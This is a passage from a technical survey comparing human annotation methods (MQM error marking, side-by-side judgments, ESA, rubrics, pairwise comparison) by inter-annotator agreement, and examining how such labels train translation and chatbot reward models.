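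| Pairs of systems | MQM | Side-by-side MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, shared a screen in the side-by-side task | 26.8% | 67.5% |
| Chinese–English, never shared a screen | 26.8% | 46.9% |
| English–German, shared a screen in the side-by-side task | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| English–German, never shared a screen | 45.6% | 63.5% |

The figures hardly fall when the category and severity must also match. For Chinese–English pairs shown on the same screen, consistency on all three was 66.9%, compared with 24.3% under ordinary MQM.

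Consistency also rose for systems that never appeared together. Song and colleagues think that practice in comparing translations may have sharpened the annotators' standards. But the ordinary MQM marks were made a year earlier, and the annotators had worked on other projects since, so their habits could have changed for other reasons. Consistency differed between pairs of systems shown together and pairs shown separately by about 21 percentage points for Chinese–English and 15 for English–German. This difference is better evidence because it comes from a single round of annotation.

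More consistent marking should produce more ties between equally good translations, and it did. Only about 7% of translation pairs tied under ordinary MQM in each language pair. Under side-by-side MQM, 17% tied for Chinese–English and 12% for English–German, and under side-by-side choice, 19% and 16% did. Some of the winners under ordinary MQM are therefore probably the result of inconsistent marking, but they would look like real preferences in a dataset built from MQM scores.

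Seeing a second translation also seems to help annotators notice errors. For Chinese–English, they marked more major accuracy errors when they rated translations side by side. They had earlier labeled some of these as terminology or style errors, but when the researchers reviewed 50 segments from one system, many of the accuracy errors had no mark at all in the older annotations. GPT-4's German translations got nearly the same normalized score with two different partners under side-by-side MQM (−0.29 and −0.31), which is some evidence against the concern that a strong partner makes a translation look worse than it is.

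The three methods often produced different verdicts on individual segments. Ordinary MQM and side-by-side choice matched on 55% of pairs. The two side-by-side methods matched on 63%, and the two MQM methods on 64%. Removing the second translation therefore changed about as many verdicts as removing the error marks.

All three methods put nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order. In the remaining pair, both MQM methods favored one system and side-by-side choice slightly favored the other, though not by a statistically significant margin. Song and colleagues attribute this to the many ties and caution that side-by-side choice may miss subtle differences. Yet it found statistically significant differences at the 5% level in eight of the ten pairs, compared with six for each form of MQM. It also cost about a third less than ordinary MQM.

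These results have several limits. The researchers excluded one Chinese–English annotator who had marked far more errors than the others under side-by-side MQM, which left 220 of the 377 segments. They tested only two language pairs. They describe the gains in agreement for expert annotators as not significant, but suggest that crowd workers might benefit more. Ordinary MQM may also have already had some of the advantages of comparison. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of language models as translation judges, points out that one person commonly sees several translations of the same source during human evaluation. Song and colleagues' annotators did too, so they could remember how they had annotated an earlier version.

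A language model that judges each translation in a separate call has no such memory, so the contrast is sharper. When *Beyond Prompts* put two translations in one call, all three tested models ranked translations better on both accuracy and fluency. With Gemini 3 Flash, the score for ranking by total MQM penalty rose from 68.0 to 73.3. The models marked fewer errors and a larger share of their marks were correct, but they did not get better at finding the right error spans. Zouhar and colleagues report that people's judgments were also less noisy with contrastive ESA than when they saw one translation at a time.

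### When annotators mark errors but set the score themselves

ESA annotators set their score with a slider labeled at four points: 0 (no meaning preserved), 33 (some meaning preserved), 66 (most meaning preserved), and 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). In the experiment that introduced ESA, annotators judged one translation at a time, as in ordinary MQM. Both methods therefore belong in the left column of the table, with MQM in the itemized row and ESA between that row and the holistic one.

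Kocmi and colleagues used 207 English–German segments from WMT 2023, each with 12 machine translations and one human translation. Eight bilingual speakers annotated them in one ESA campaign, and ten translators did so in a second. Ten professionals with MQM experience annotated the same material under MQM in a similar interface. Two months later, annotators repeated the task so that the researchers could measure how closely their new judgments matched their earlier ones.

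| Measure | ESA, different annotators | MQM, different annotators | ESA, same annotator | MQM, same annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of scores | 0.254 | 0.116 | 0.149 | 0.207 |
| Linear correlation of scores | 0.482 | 0.281 | 0.403 | 0.189 |
| Marked an error in the same segment | 66.6% | 40.1% | 69.6% | 61.9% |
| Marked a major error in the same segment | 84.8% | 62.9% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

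The comparison between different annotators exaggerates ESA's advantage. For ESA, the researchers compared their own two campaigns, which used the same interface and showed the translations in the same order. For MQM, they compared their new campaign with WMT's, which had used another interface and another order. One MQM group also marked six times as many errors per segment as the other, and groups that far apart will often disagree about whether a segment contains any error at all. The two ESA groups differed less, at 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment.

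ESA's lead is less clear in the figures for the same annotator, which avoid most of these problems. MQM is ahead on rank correlation in Kocmi and colleagues' table, 0.207 to 0.149, although they write that ESA scored higher on every measure. ESA annotators' rankings also matched other people's more closely than their own from two months earlier, an odd result that suggests these correlations are unstable. When MQM annotators repeated the task, only 29% of the errors they marked overlapped with one they had marked before, and only 12% also had the same severity and category.

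The garbled-translation test described earlier also allows a comparison between ESA and MQM.

| Annotators' response to the garbled version | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the garbled words | 56% | 76% |
| Scored it below the original | 86% | 78% |

MQM annotators marked the damage more often, but ESA annotators more often gave the damaged version a worse score. The MQM penalty counts only the errors that annotators mark, whereas ESA annotators can lower the score for a problem without highlighting it, and many evidently did.

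Other results also favor annotators' own scores over scores calculated from the errors they marked. Kocmi and colleagues treated WMT's original MQM scores as the standard and measured how well other sets of scores ranked individual segments.

| Scores | Rank correlation with WMT's MQM |
|---|---|
| ESA by bilingual speakers, own score | 0.227 |
| ESA by bilingual speakers, calculated from marks | 0.170 |
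| ESA by translators, own score | 0.250 |
| ESA by translators, calculated from marks | 0.236 |
| New MQM campaign | 0.189 |
| WMT's direct scores, no error marks | 0.209 |

The most surprising result is in the last two rows, where direct scores from people who had marked nothing matched WMT's MQM slightly better than a second MQM campaign did. At this level, who annotates seems to matter at least as much as which method they use. Marking errors still seemed useful for ranking whole systems. ESA and the second MQM campaign each put 94.9% of the 78 pairs of translation systems in the same order as WMT's MQM, and direct scoring did noticeably worse.

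ESA was also faster, with a median time per segment, averaged over annotators, of 34 seconds, compared with 49 under MQM. The researchers could not show how much the error marks added to agreement, because they were unable to repeat direct scoring with a new group. The advantage of the annotator's own score also depends on people finding the errors themselves. With machine-suggested marks, as described earlier, scores calculated from the marks agreed more than the annotators' own scores did.

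### Rating or comparing paintings

Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings tests the holistic row of the table. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, but did not mark faults. Each expert judged the same paintings on the same five qualities both singly and in pairs, so the main difference between the methods was whether a second painting was on the screen.

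The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons and received only one rating from each expert for each quality, so random mistakes had more chance to cancel out in the comparisons. Agreement on single judgments is the fairer test, so the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons of the same pairs. Kappa was 0.373 for real comparisons and 0.306 for converted ratings. Real comparisons produced higher agreement in 12 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality.

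The advantage in ranking was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for coloration, perhaps because a second painting helps most when the standard is vague. Raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%, even though the researchers had given them sample paintings for each score to prevent such differences.

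Familiarity may have contributed to the result, because the experts rated every painting, rested for two days, and only then made the comparisons. The comparisons also took about 108 hours in total, compared with 7 for the ratings. On average, one expert's comparisons produced a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from the full panel's comparisons, while three experts' combined ratings reached 0.910 with the ranking from the full panel's ratings. These correlations are with different rankings, but adding raters seems to be a faster way to rank a fixed set of items. Time is less of a problem for preference data, because most pairs need only one comparison, and each comparison took 21 to 28 seconds, compared with 12 to 46 for a rating.

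*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) converted ratings in a similar way. Eight people judged how well captions described images, and their comparisons agreed with one another more than their converted ratings did. The conversion left out pairs that a person had rated equally.

### Yes-or-no questions about video

Annotators can agree less when they compare two outputs than when they judge one. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators decided whether single generated videos passed or failed on a specific quality, such as whether bodies and objects kept a plausible shape. They also compared pairs of videos. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.494 for the pass-or-fail judgments and 0.352 for the comparisons.

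This doesn't isolate the effect of the second video, because the question changed too. For pass or fail, the annotators followed written criteria, and one clearly deformed hand can be enough to fail a video. When both videos have deformities, an annotator comparing them has to decide which is worse. The comparisons also had more possible answers, since the reported figures imply chance agreement of about 30% for comparisons and 55% for pass or fail. The study does show that a concrete question about one output can be easier to agree on than a comparison between two outputs of similar quality.

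*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) took yes-or-no questions much further, breaking visual quality into 61 questions about images and 64 about videos. After training, and with more than ten examples for each judgment, annotators gave consistent answers 89.29% of the time for images and 89.33% for videos. By contrast, Lian and colleagues note that in one trial for another dataset, VideoScore, annotators who rated videos on a multi-level scale had a kappa below 0.1.

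The gap between these figures is smaller than it looks. The 89% is raw agreement, and Xu and colleagues had to rebalance the yes and no answers before training their model, so the labels were uneven. An agreement of 89.3% would mean a kappa of about 0.41 if annotators answered "yes" to 90% of the questions, and 0.79 if they answered "yes" to half. The annotators also had different training and judged different videos. Rating scales can produce better agreement than VideoScore's result suggests. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports substantial agreement among professionals who rated videos from 1 to 3, after repeated calibration until their agreement stopped changing. These results don't show how well the same annotators would agree on the same videos with a checklist and with a rating scale.

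### Labeling what a chatbot does

A study of chatbots did use the same outputs for both. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, each about 30 turns long. Crowdworkers then judged them in four ways:

- They rated a whole conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as relevance and consistency.
- They rated every chatbot turn from 1 to 5 on the same qualities.
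- They compared two conversations on those qualities.
- They answered yes-or-no questions about every chatbot turn, such as whether it contradicted something the chatbot had said earlier.

The last method, ABC-Eval, is close to error annotation because most of its 16 labels describe faults, although some describe good behavior such as empathy. Comparing it with ratings tests the effect of itemizing when annotators see one output. Comparing whole-conversation ratings with pairwise judgments tests the effect of adding a second output without itemizing.

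Annotators agreed more on most of the behavior labels than on most of the ratings and comparisons. Turn-by-turn ratings covered the same turns without the same benefit, so smaller units of text do not explain the difference. Annotators seem to find it easier to agree on whether a turn contradicts an earlier one than on how consistent it is from 1 to 5. The behavior labels were also better overall at predicting how the students who had held the conversations judged their quality.

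Training may account for part of the advantage. Before using the behavior labels, annotators had to work through three practice conversations with explanations of their mistakes, and those who made too many mistakes in the last one could not continue. The ratings and comparisons had no such test.

The pilot studies suggest that the labels also worked because annotators considered only a few at a time. In the first pilot, annotators had to keep track of 4 to 9 labels at once, and alpha was 0.18. When the work was split into tasks with 1 to 4 related labels, alpha rose to 0.49. The second group had more graduate-level annotators, but alpha also rose among graduate-level annotators alone, from 0.39 to 0.50. These pilots were tiny and used different conversations. If the result holds up, MQM annotators, who look for every type of error in one pass, might also agree more if their task were split.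 Splitting the task takes time, however. The final set of behavior labels took 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 for ratings of the whole conversation and 4.4 for comparisons.

A second conversation made little consistent difference. A follow-up, *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023), reports the alphas for these crowdworkers and adds two other groups. The crowdworkers' alphas across all eight qualities averaged 0.28 for ratings and 0.30 for comparisons. Comparisons had a much higher alpha for overall quality, but not in every group.

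| Annotators | Ratings of overall quality | Comparisons of overall quality | Conversations and pairs judged twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.29 | 0.47 | 108 and 54 |
| Chatbot developers | 0.61 | 1.00 | 25 and 11 |
| Students | 0.46 | −0.15 | 37 and 19 |

The perfect agreement among developers is based on 11 pairs, and the students' negative alpha on 19, so neither is reliable. The developers agreed with one another more than the other groups did on most qualities, which suggests that expertise, a variable missing from the four-cell table, affects agreement. But there were only three developers, all from one project, and people who build chatbots together may share opinions that users don't have. The developers also saw larger differences between the chatbots than the other groups did, so their agreement does not make them good stand-ins for ordinary users.

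### Comparative judgment in schools

Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, which award points against a list of criteria. In comparative judgment, a teacher instead picks the better of two pieces of writing, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. The two methods are in diagonally opposite cells of the table, so comparing them changes both whether the judgment is itemized or holistic and whether the teacher judges one text or two.

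No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* describes comparative judgment as far more reliable than it feels to the people doing it. The organization runs such assessments, so it has an interest in the answer. The article also cites a more modest finding from research by Ofqual, England's exams regulator, that comparative judgment is as accurate as traditional marking. *Comparative Judgement compared with traditional writing assessments*, also from No More Marking, calls the results of the two methods broadly similar and attributes many of the differences to rigid use of rubrics. The organization's *How reliably can we judge writing?* warns that reliability figures from different assessments are hard to compare because they depend on the scales used.

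*Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) provides a cleaner test. Crowdworkers marked short student answers by either putting each one in a category or comparing it with another answer. Both methods are holistic, since neither asked them to itemize faults. Agreement (alpha) was 0.66 for categories and 0.80 for comparisons. Accuracy against the researchers' own labels was also higher for comparisons, at 86% versus 73%, so by that standard the crowdworkers weren't just agreeing on the same mistakes.

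Rubrics seem to cause more trouble with complex professional work. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes an experiment in which attorneys judged answers of known quality. Their pairwise choices recovered the order of quality almost perfectly, but their rubric scores barely did, and the rubric scorers agreed with one another only moderately. This is another diagonal comparison, so it cannot show whether the rubric or the lack of a second answer caused the poorer results. The review also reports that when language models judged answers to US exams, comparing two answers with a rubric worked as well as ordinary rubric grading. It finds that finer sets of labels lower agreement, which is consistent with ABC-Eval's pilots.

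### How much each change adds

The effect of a second output is clearest where the judging task otherwise stayed roughly the same. The figures below are alphas, except the one for the paintings, which is a kappa.

| Material | One output at a time | Side by side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translations, with error marks | 0.218 | 0.251 | +0.03 |
| English–German translations, with error marks | 0.235 | 0.359 | +0.12 |
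| Chinese paintings | 0.306 | 0.373 | +0.07 |
| Short student answers | 0.66 | 0.80 | +0.14 |
| Chatbot conversations, average of eight qualities | 0.28 | 0.30 | +0.02 |

Only the differences can be compared across rows, and only roughly, for the reasons given at the start of this section. The differences suggest that a second output usually raises agreement, by anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.14. The gain may be smallest for long texts, since it was small for both the chatbot conversations, which were by far the longest material, and the longest translations. The video study is the exception, but the researchers also changed the question in that study.

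The effect of itemizing is less certain. Song and colleagues' translation experiment is the only comparison that used the same annotators and showed them two outputs at once. Marking errors raised alpha by 0.01 for one language pair and 0.12 for the other. For single outputs, ABC-Eval indicates that narrow yes-or-no questions can produce more agreement than ratings, but its annotators had extra training for those questions. ESA kept the error marks and mainly changed how annotators reached a score, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the marks themselves.

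When Song and colleagues showed annotators two translations together and reduced their error marks to a verdict on the pair, the verdicts agreed at least as well as direct choices did. People do disagree about the details, as they do with chatbot responses, where annotators can agree on a choice but not on the spans behind it. But much of the apparent weakness of MQM in that experiment came from showing one translation at a time, and a developer can show two together and still collect the marks. These results do not support the idea that error annotation is unreliable because it asks for too much detail.

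## Which kind of annotation trains the better model?

A model can learn from labels that other annotators would not have given, so agreement between annotators doesn't settle which labels a developer should collect. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues had the same four people highlight what they disliked in two responses and then choose the better one. The annotators agreed moderately on the choices (kappa 0.47) and hardly at all on the highlights, yet the highlights led to the better model. Whether other developers can expect the same result depends partly on which of several methods they use to train on highlights.

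### From marks to a training signal

In the earlier example of the German meeting notice, translation A has a penalty of 5 for giving the wrong day, and translation B has a penalty of 3 for three minor errors.

The most direct method is to train a model to predict the score. If h is the human score for a translation y of source x (−5 for A and −3 for B), training minimizes

loss = (r(x, y) − h)²

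Many automatic translation metrics learn by this kind of regression. A developer can also compare the two scores and feed the winner, B, into the Bradley-Terry loss as the chosen response. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, keep the size of the difference as well by subtracting it inside the sigmoid:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here m is the difference between the two human scores, which is 2 in the example. A reward model that scored B 2 points above A would have a loss of 0.13 without m and 0.69 with it, so including m pushes the model's scores for A and B further apart during training.

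Both methods reduce the marks to one number per translation and discard their location. Training with Annotations, a method that Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) present in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, uses the location and needs no reward model. It trains the translation model directly to make the marked words less likely:

loss for an error span = −w × log(1 − p)

Here w is the severity weight, and p is the probability the model assigns to the whole span in that context. The loss is 2.55 if the model gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.4, and falls to 0.26 at 0.05. Words before the first error get the usual loss of −log p, which makes them more likely. The loss leaves out words after the first error because they continue a sentence that the model should no longer be writing.

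A developer can also have the marked span corrected and use the original and corrected versions as a preference pair. Replacing "Thursday" with "Tuesday" in translation A gives a better translation that differs from the original by one word.

Rubric rewards start from a list of criteria instead of a list of errors. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each criterion has a weight w, and a verifier sets c to 1 if the response meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't:

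reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short lists of criteria. Suppose the criteria for the meeting notice are the right day (weight 5), the reason for the change (3) and correct English (2). Translation A meets the last two and earns 0.5, while B meets the first two and earns 0.8. A fault that no criterion covers does not lower the reward.

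### Repairing what annotators disliked

In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, answered each question twice with the source document in its prompt. Annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in both answers and ticked their reasons on a list, such as "It's too wordy." The list came from a pilot study and had 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Annotators said which answer was better only after they had finished highlighting and ticking reasons.

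Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. The full task took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9% more than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. The difference may be small because most of the time goes into reading two long answers carefully, which both tasks require.

Llama then rewrote its own answers, fixing one disliked passage at a time from beginning to end. Each version formed a preference pair with the one before it, so 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama on different sets of pairs and compared the resulting models on new prompts. Human judges made 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and a GPT-4-based judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts.

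| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites, as examples to imitate | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| A/B choices | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and first repair | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Single repairs, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Single repairs, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

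Elo is a rating system from chess that estimates how often one competitor beats another:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

In human judgments, the model trained on the full set of repairs scored 169 points higher than the model trained on A/B choices, so it should win about 73% of comparisons between them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81% of comparisons, which only just rules out a tie. The model judge gives a clearer result, with an interval of 207 to 291 points.

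Having more pairs explains little of the gain. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their protocol yields about ten pairs in the time a choice yields one, but they warn against simply counting pairs, and cutting the repairs from 1,303 to 277 lowered the human-judged score by only 14 points. Variety among the repairs may matter more. First repairs always address whatever the annotator disliked earliest in the answer, and a model trained on them scored 95 points lower with human judges and 167 points lower with the model judge than one trained on the same number of repairs from all parts of the answers.

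### Did the marks help, or the rewriting?

The A/B pairs contained two answers that Llama sampled independently, whereas all the other pairs contained a rewrite. Llama might have improved its answers if asked to rewrite them without any marks. CH-Wang and colleagues did not train a model on unguided rewrites, or on rewrites guided by marks in random places, so their results cannot separate the effect of the marks from the effect of rewriting. They mention that a model could supply the feedback itself, but they had not tried this.

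The training also differed in loss function and starting model. The researchers tried four loss functions with each kind of pair and kept the one that worked best on separate validation data. This was direct preference optimization (DPO) for A/B pairs and, for the rewrites, a loss suited to pairs of similar responses. DPO sometimes made the model break down completely when the two responses differed by a single repair. The A/B model started from the original Llama, while the rewrite-trained models started from a version trained to imitate the final rewrites. The starting point alone can't explain much of the difference in results, because that version was no better than the original.

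*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) gives some idea of what rewriting can do with less human guidance. Petukhova and Kochmar started with tutors' replies that people had already labeled on eight qualities, such as whether the reply located the student's mistake, and built training pairs in two ways. For 2,979 pairs, they scored each reply by a fixed weighted sum of its labels and preferred the one with the higher score. For another 11,346, they had Claude Sonnet 4 improve or worsen replies, often in one respect at a time. The human labels helped decide which replies to change, but nobody marked the passages that needed changing.

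The reward models then predicted human choices on 414 pairs, with an accuracy of 68 or 69%, depending on the model, for either kind of training data. Edits without marked passages therefore worked about as well as computed scores, which makes it more plausible that rewriting produced a good part of CH-Wang and colleagues' gain. The smallest model made mostly different mistakes under the two methods, and combining the weighted pairs with one type of edit raised its accuracy to 74%. The same combination brought the two larger models only to 70%. Petukhova and Kochmar tried several combinations on the same test pairs, so the best result may be partly due to chance.

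Their data also shows how a weighted sum of labels can choose the wrong winner. A student answers 99 when asked for 6 times 9 + 2. One reply explains the order of operations and scores 4.55. Another, "Great try! What was your first step?", scores only 3.30 because it does not locate the mistake. People preferred the second reply because it led the student toward finding the mistake. None of the eight labels distinguishes a helpful question from a full explanation, so no choice of weights could reliably reward the question.

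### Why labels with little agreement can still be useful

Two annotators can disagree because one is wrong or because each noticed something different. Suppose an answer has 12 real faults and each annotator marks three of them at random. On average, they share fewer than one mark and their F1 is 0.25, even though every fault they marked is real and fixing it would improve the answer.

When two people choose differently between two answers and one answer really is better, one of them must be wrong. If the two options are equally common, a kappa of 0.47 means that annotators agree about 73.5% of the time. If they also make mistakes independently and equally often, each is right about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.735. About one training pair in six would then mark the worse answer as better.

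CH-Wang and colleagues did not ask annotators to mark every fault, and they argue that annotators would often have accepted one another's marks. The MQM re-annotation experiment supports this for translation, because reviewers added far more marks to a colleague's work than they deleted. In the chatbot study, nobody reviewed anyone else's marks, and careless highlighting could also explain the negligible agreement. The main evidence against carelessness is the quality of the trained model, but that may come from the rewriting instead.

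Missing marks do more damage to some training methods than to others. The repair method acts only on marked passages, so it doesn't depend on the rest of the answer being good. An MQM total counts unmarked text as error-free, because that text adds nothing to the penalty. Training with Annotations makes unmarked words before the first marked error more likely, so the model learns to imitate any error the annotator overlooked there.

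A repair also makes clear what the label refers to. Most of the text stays the same after one repair, so the preference applies to a small change. Two independently written answers can differ in hundreds of words, any of which could explain the annotator's choice.

For some purposes, though, a choice is enough. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) analyzes HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators chose a response, rated the strength of their preference and wrote comments. An individual's choice contained most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and the rating and comments added little. This test favors choices, since the majority was a count of choices. The comments were much more useful for predicting how strongly the annotator preferred one response. They added 0.89 bits of information beyond the choice, but roughly zero when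 they were shuffled among annotators.

### Using the same translation errors in different ways

Studies that compare error marks with preference choices usually give annotators a different task for each. Zhang and colleagues instead used one set of error marks and changed only how a model learned from it. They trained small translation models on MQM annotations of about 59,000 translations from WMT's 2020 and 2021 competitions. For DPO, they totaled each translation's error penalties and paired any two translations of the same source whose totals differed. For Training with Annotations, they used the marked spans. They also trained a model to imitate all the translations without using the marks.

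| Training method | MetricX, English–German | COMET, English–German | MetricX, Chinese–English | COMET, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.203 | 0.429 | 4.938 | 0.066 |
| Imitating every translation | 3.573 | 0.481 | 4.253 | 0.255 |
| DPO on penalty totals | 3.792 | 0.455 | 4.072 | 0.113 |
| Training with Annotations | 2.944 | 0.507 | 4.091 | 0.277 |

On the automatic metrics MetricX (lower is better) and COMET (higher is better), Training with Annotations was clearly best for English–German. DPO did worse than imitation on that pair, even though imitation did not use the marks. For Chinese–English, Training with Annotations tied with DPO on MetricX and beat it on COMET.

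Pairs may still be a good use of error marks in other settings. In this comparison, the competition entries were better on average than the model's own translations, so imitating them helped, and Training with Annotations, unlike DPO, includes imitation. The DPO pairs also included near-ties, such as two translations separated by one minor punctuation error.

Another of the study's baselines better isolates the value of knowing where the errors are. It trained the model to imitate error-free translations and penalized the whole of any translation with an error. When this baseline and the full method both also used human reference translations, adding error locations improved MetricX from 3.158 to 2.882 for English–German, but only from 3.993 to 3.965 for Chinese–English. Imitating just the references and error-free translations also came close to the full method, scoring 2.950 for English–German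 and 4.004 for Chinese–English.

Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. For English–German, most of the improvement over plain imitation came from ignoring everything after the first error. This lowered MetricX from 3.325 to 2.944, after penalizing the error spans had lowered it from 3.488 to 3.325. For Chinese–English, ignoring the later text did not help. The marks may therefore have been valuable largely because they showed where the reliable part of a translation ended. The study had no human evaluation of the results, and its version of MetricX was trained on the same MQM data, although COMET was not.

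The loss treats each span as a unit because not every part of it is wrong. If a model writes "blessing in disguise" where it should have written "blessing in adversity," and its vocabulary splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise," only "dis" is a mistake, because "guise" is the sensible way to continue after it. Lowering the probability of the whole span lets training make "dis" less likely without changing the probability of "guise" after "dis."

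### Rewards for individual words

Training with Annotations learns from translations that people have already marked. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new outputs, so a model has to mark them. Fine-Grained RLHF (Wu et al., 2023) was an early method of this kind for chatbots. Its reward models score parts of a response separately. According to Zhang and colleagues, rewards for particular spans gave better results than one reward for the whole response. Wu and colleagues found that people took about as long to mark errors in long answers as to give each answer an overall label.

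The method depends on how well a model can imitate the annotators. When Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro mark translations, its marks overlapped with human marks by only 0.19 (character F1). Even the human translators' first-pass marks overlapped with one another by only about a third.

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) uses xCOMET, a metric that predicts error spans and severities, to reward each word of a translation. It tests several ways of turning severity into a number. The COMET scores below are for English-to-French translation, and higher is better.

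| Reward scheme | Correct word | Minor error | Major error | Critical error | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | – | – | 86.01 |
| MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| New scheme | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| New scheme, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| MQM, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

Training with the MQM weights did no better than leaving out reinforcement learning, while the new scheme gained more than a point. Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference to the new scheme's gradual steps, arguing that sudden jumps in reward make training unstable. But gradual steps can't be the whole explanation, because the reversed version of their scheme is just as gradual, with each value double the one before, and it did not help.

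The schemes also weigh severity differently. The new scheme gives a word with a minor error 4 points less than a correct word and one with a major error 6 points less, a ratio of 1.5 instead of MQM's 5. Correcting a minor error therefore raises the reward more than turning a major error into a minor one. A low ratio may suit error marks made by a model, because misjudging severity then changes the reward less. Word-by-word rewards also penalize long error spans more than short ones, whereas MQM penalizes both equally. Weights that work well for ranking translation systems may not be suitable for training them.

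Human judges saw the benefit of word-level training only on some texts. Two translators scored translations of 200 English–German news passages, with mostly short sentences, out of 100. Their average scores were 66.9 and 56.1 for word-level training, and 66.8 and 57.6 for training on one score per translation. On a newer set with longer texts and a stronger model, word-level training averaged 82.6, 2.3 points higher than training on overall scores, and its lead was greatest on the longest texts. A single score is less informative about a long text because it could refer to any part of it. Locating errors may therefore help more with chatbot responses, which are often long, than with ordinary translation.

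### Predicting scores or learning from pairs

Tan and Monz tested whether a model should learn human scores directly or only the order they imply. Their training data combined MQM scores with direct scores from WMT. They compared their pairwise model with COMET-22, which started from the same pretrained model but learned by regression. The pairwise model put 85.8% of pairs of translation systems in the right order, compared with 82.8% for COMET-22. For individual segments, the figures were 55.4% and 54.5%. COMET-22 was an existing metric, so the two models may have differed in more than their training loss.

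Differences in strictness between annotators could explain the advantage of pairs. When one annotator judges both translations, strictness hardly affects which one ranks higher. But a regression model is trained to predict the scores themselves, and similar translations may have low scores from a strict annotator and much higher scores from a lenient one.

Training on pairs also caused a problem. The reward model's scores drifted upward to an average of 17, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores and puts no limit on their size. Tan and Monz added a penalty for scores outside the range from −3 to 3, which raised the average of system and segment accuracy in a two-billion-parameter model from 65.9% to 72.9%. Then using the margin m to account for the gap between human scores raised segment accuracy from 54.9% to 55.2% but lowered system accuracy from 90.9%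 to 89.8%. Information about the size of a preference therefore made little difference here, though the test measured rankings and did not involve the trades between prompts that concerned Whitfill and Slocum.

The pairwise model was also a slightly better source of rewards. When it replaced xCOMET in choosing the training pairs for a 13-billion-parameter translation model, COMET scores rose from 85.6 to 85.9 on one test set and from 83.0 to 83.3 on another. None of these results show that asking annotators to choose between translations works better than asking them to mark errors, because the pairs all came from scores. They suggest that a developer who has error marks may get a better model by training it to compare error totals than to predict them.

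### Rubrics and checklists for assistants

Recent work on general assistants often divides the reward into separate criteria without using human annotation. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually guided by a reference answer, and another model checks responses against them. Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and science questions. Compared with a policy whose judge rated each response from 1 to 10, it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science exam.

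Part of the improvement came from the reference answers. A smaller experiment, which tested policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, separates the two effects.

| How the judge rated responses | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Overall score guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A rubric raised the score by about 8 points without a reference answer and by about 4 points with one. Human-written rubrics did about as well as the best model-written ones, at 34.8%. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which gives an advantage to a policy trained with them. The science exam does not use rubrics, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of a general improvement.

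The best version had the judge read the rubric and then choose one overall score. The weighted sum did less well, and Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights may be brittle. ESA annotators' own scores also did better than totals calculated from the errors they marked. Listing faults seems to help both people and models judge quality, but adding them up with fixed weights may lose some of the benefit.

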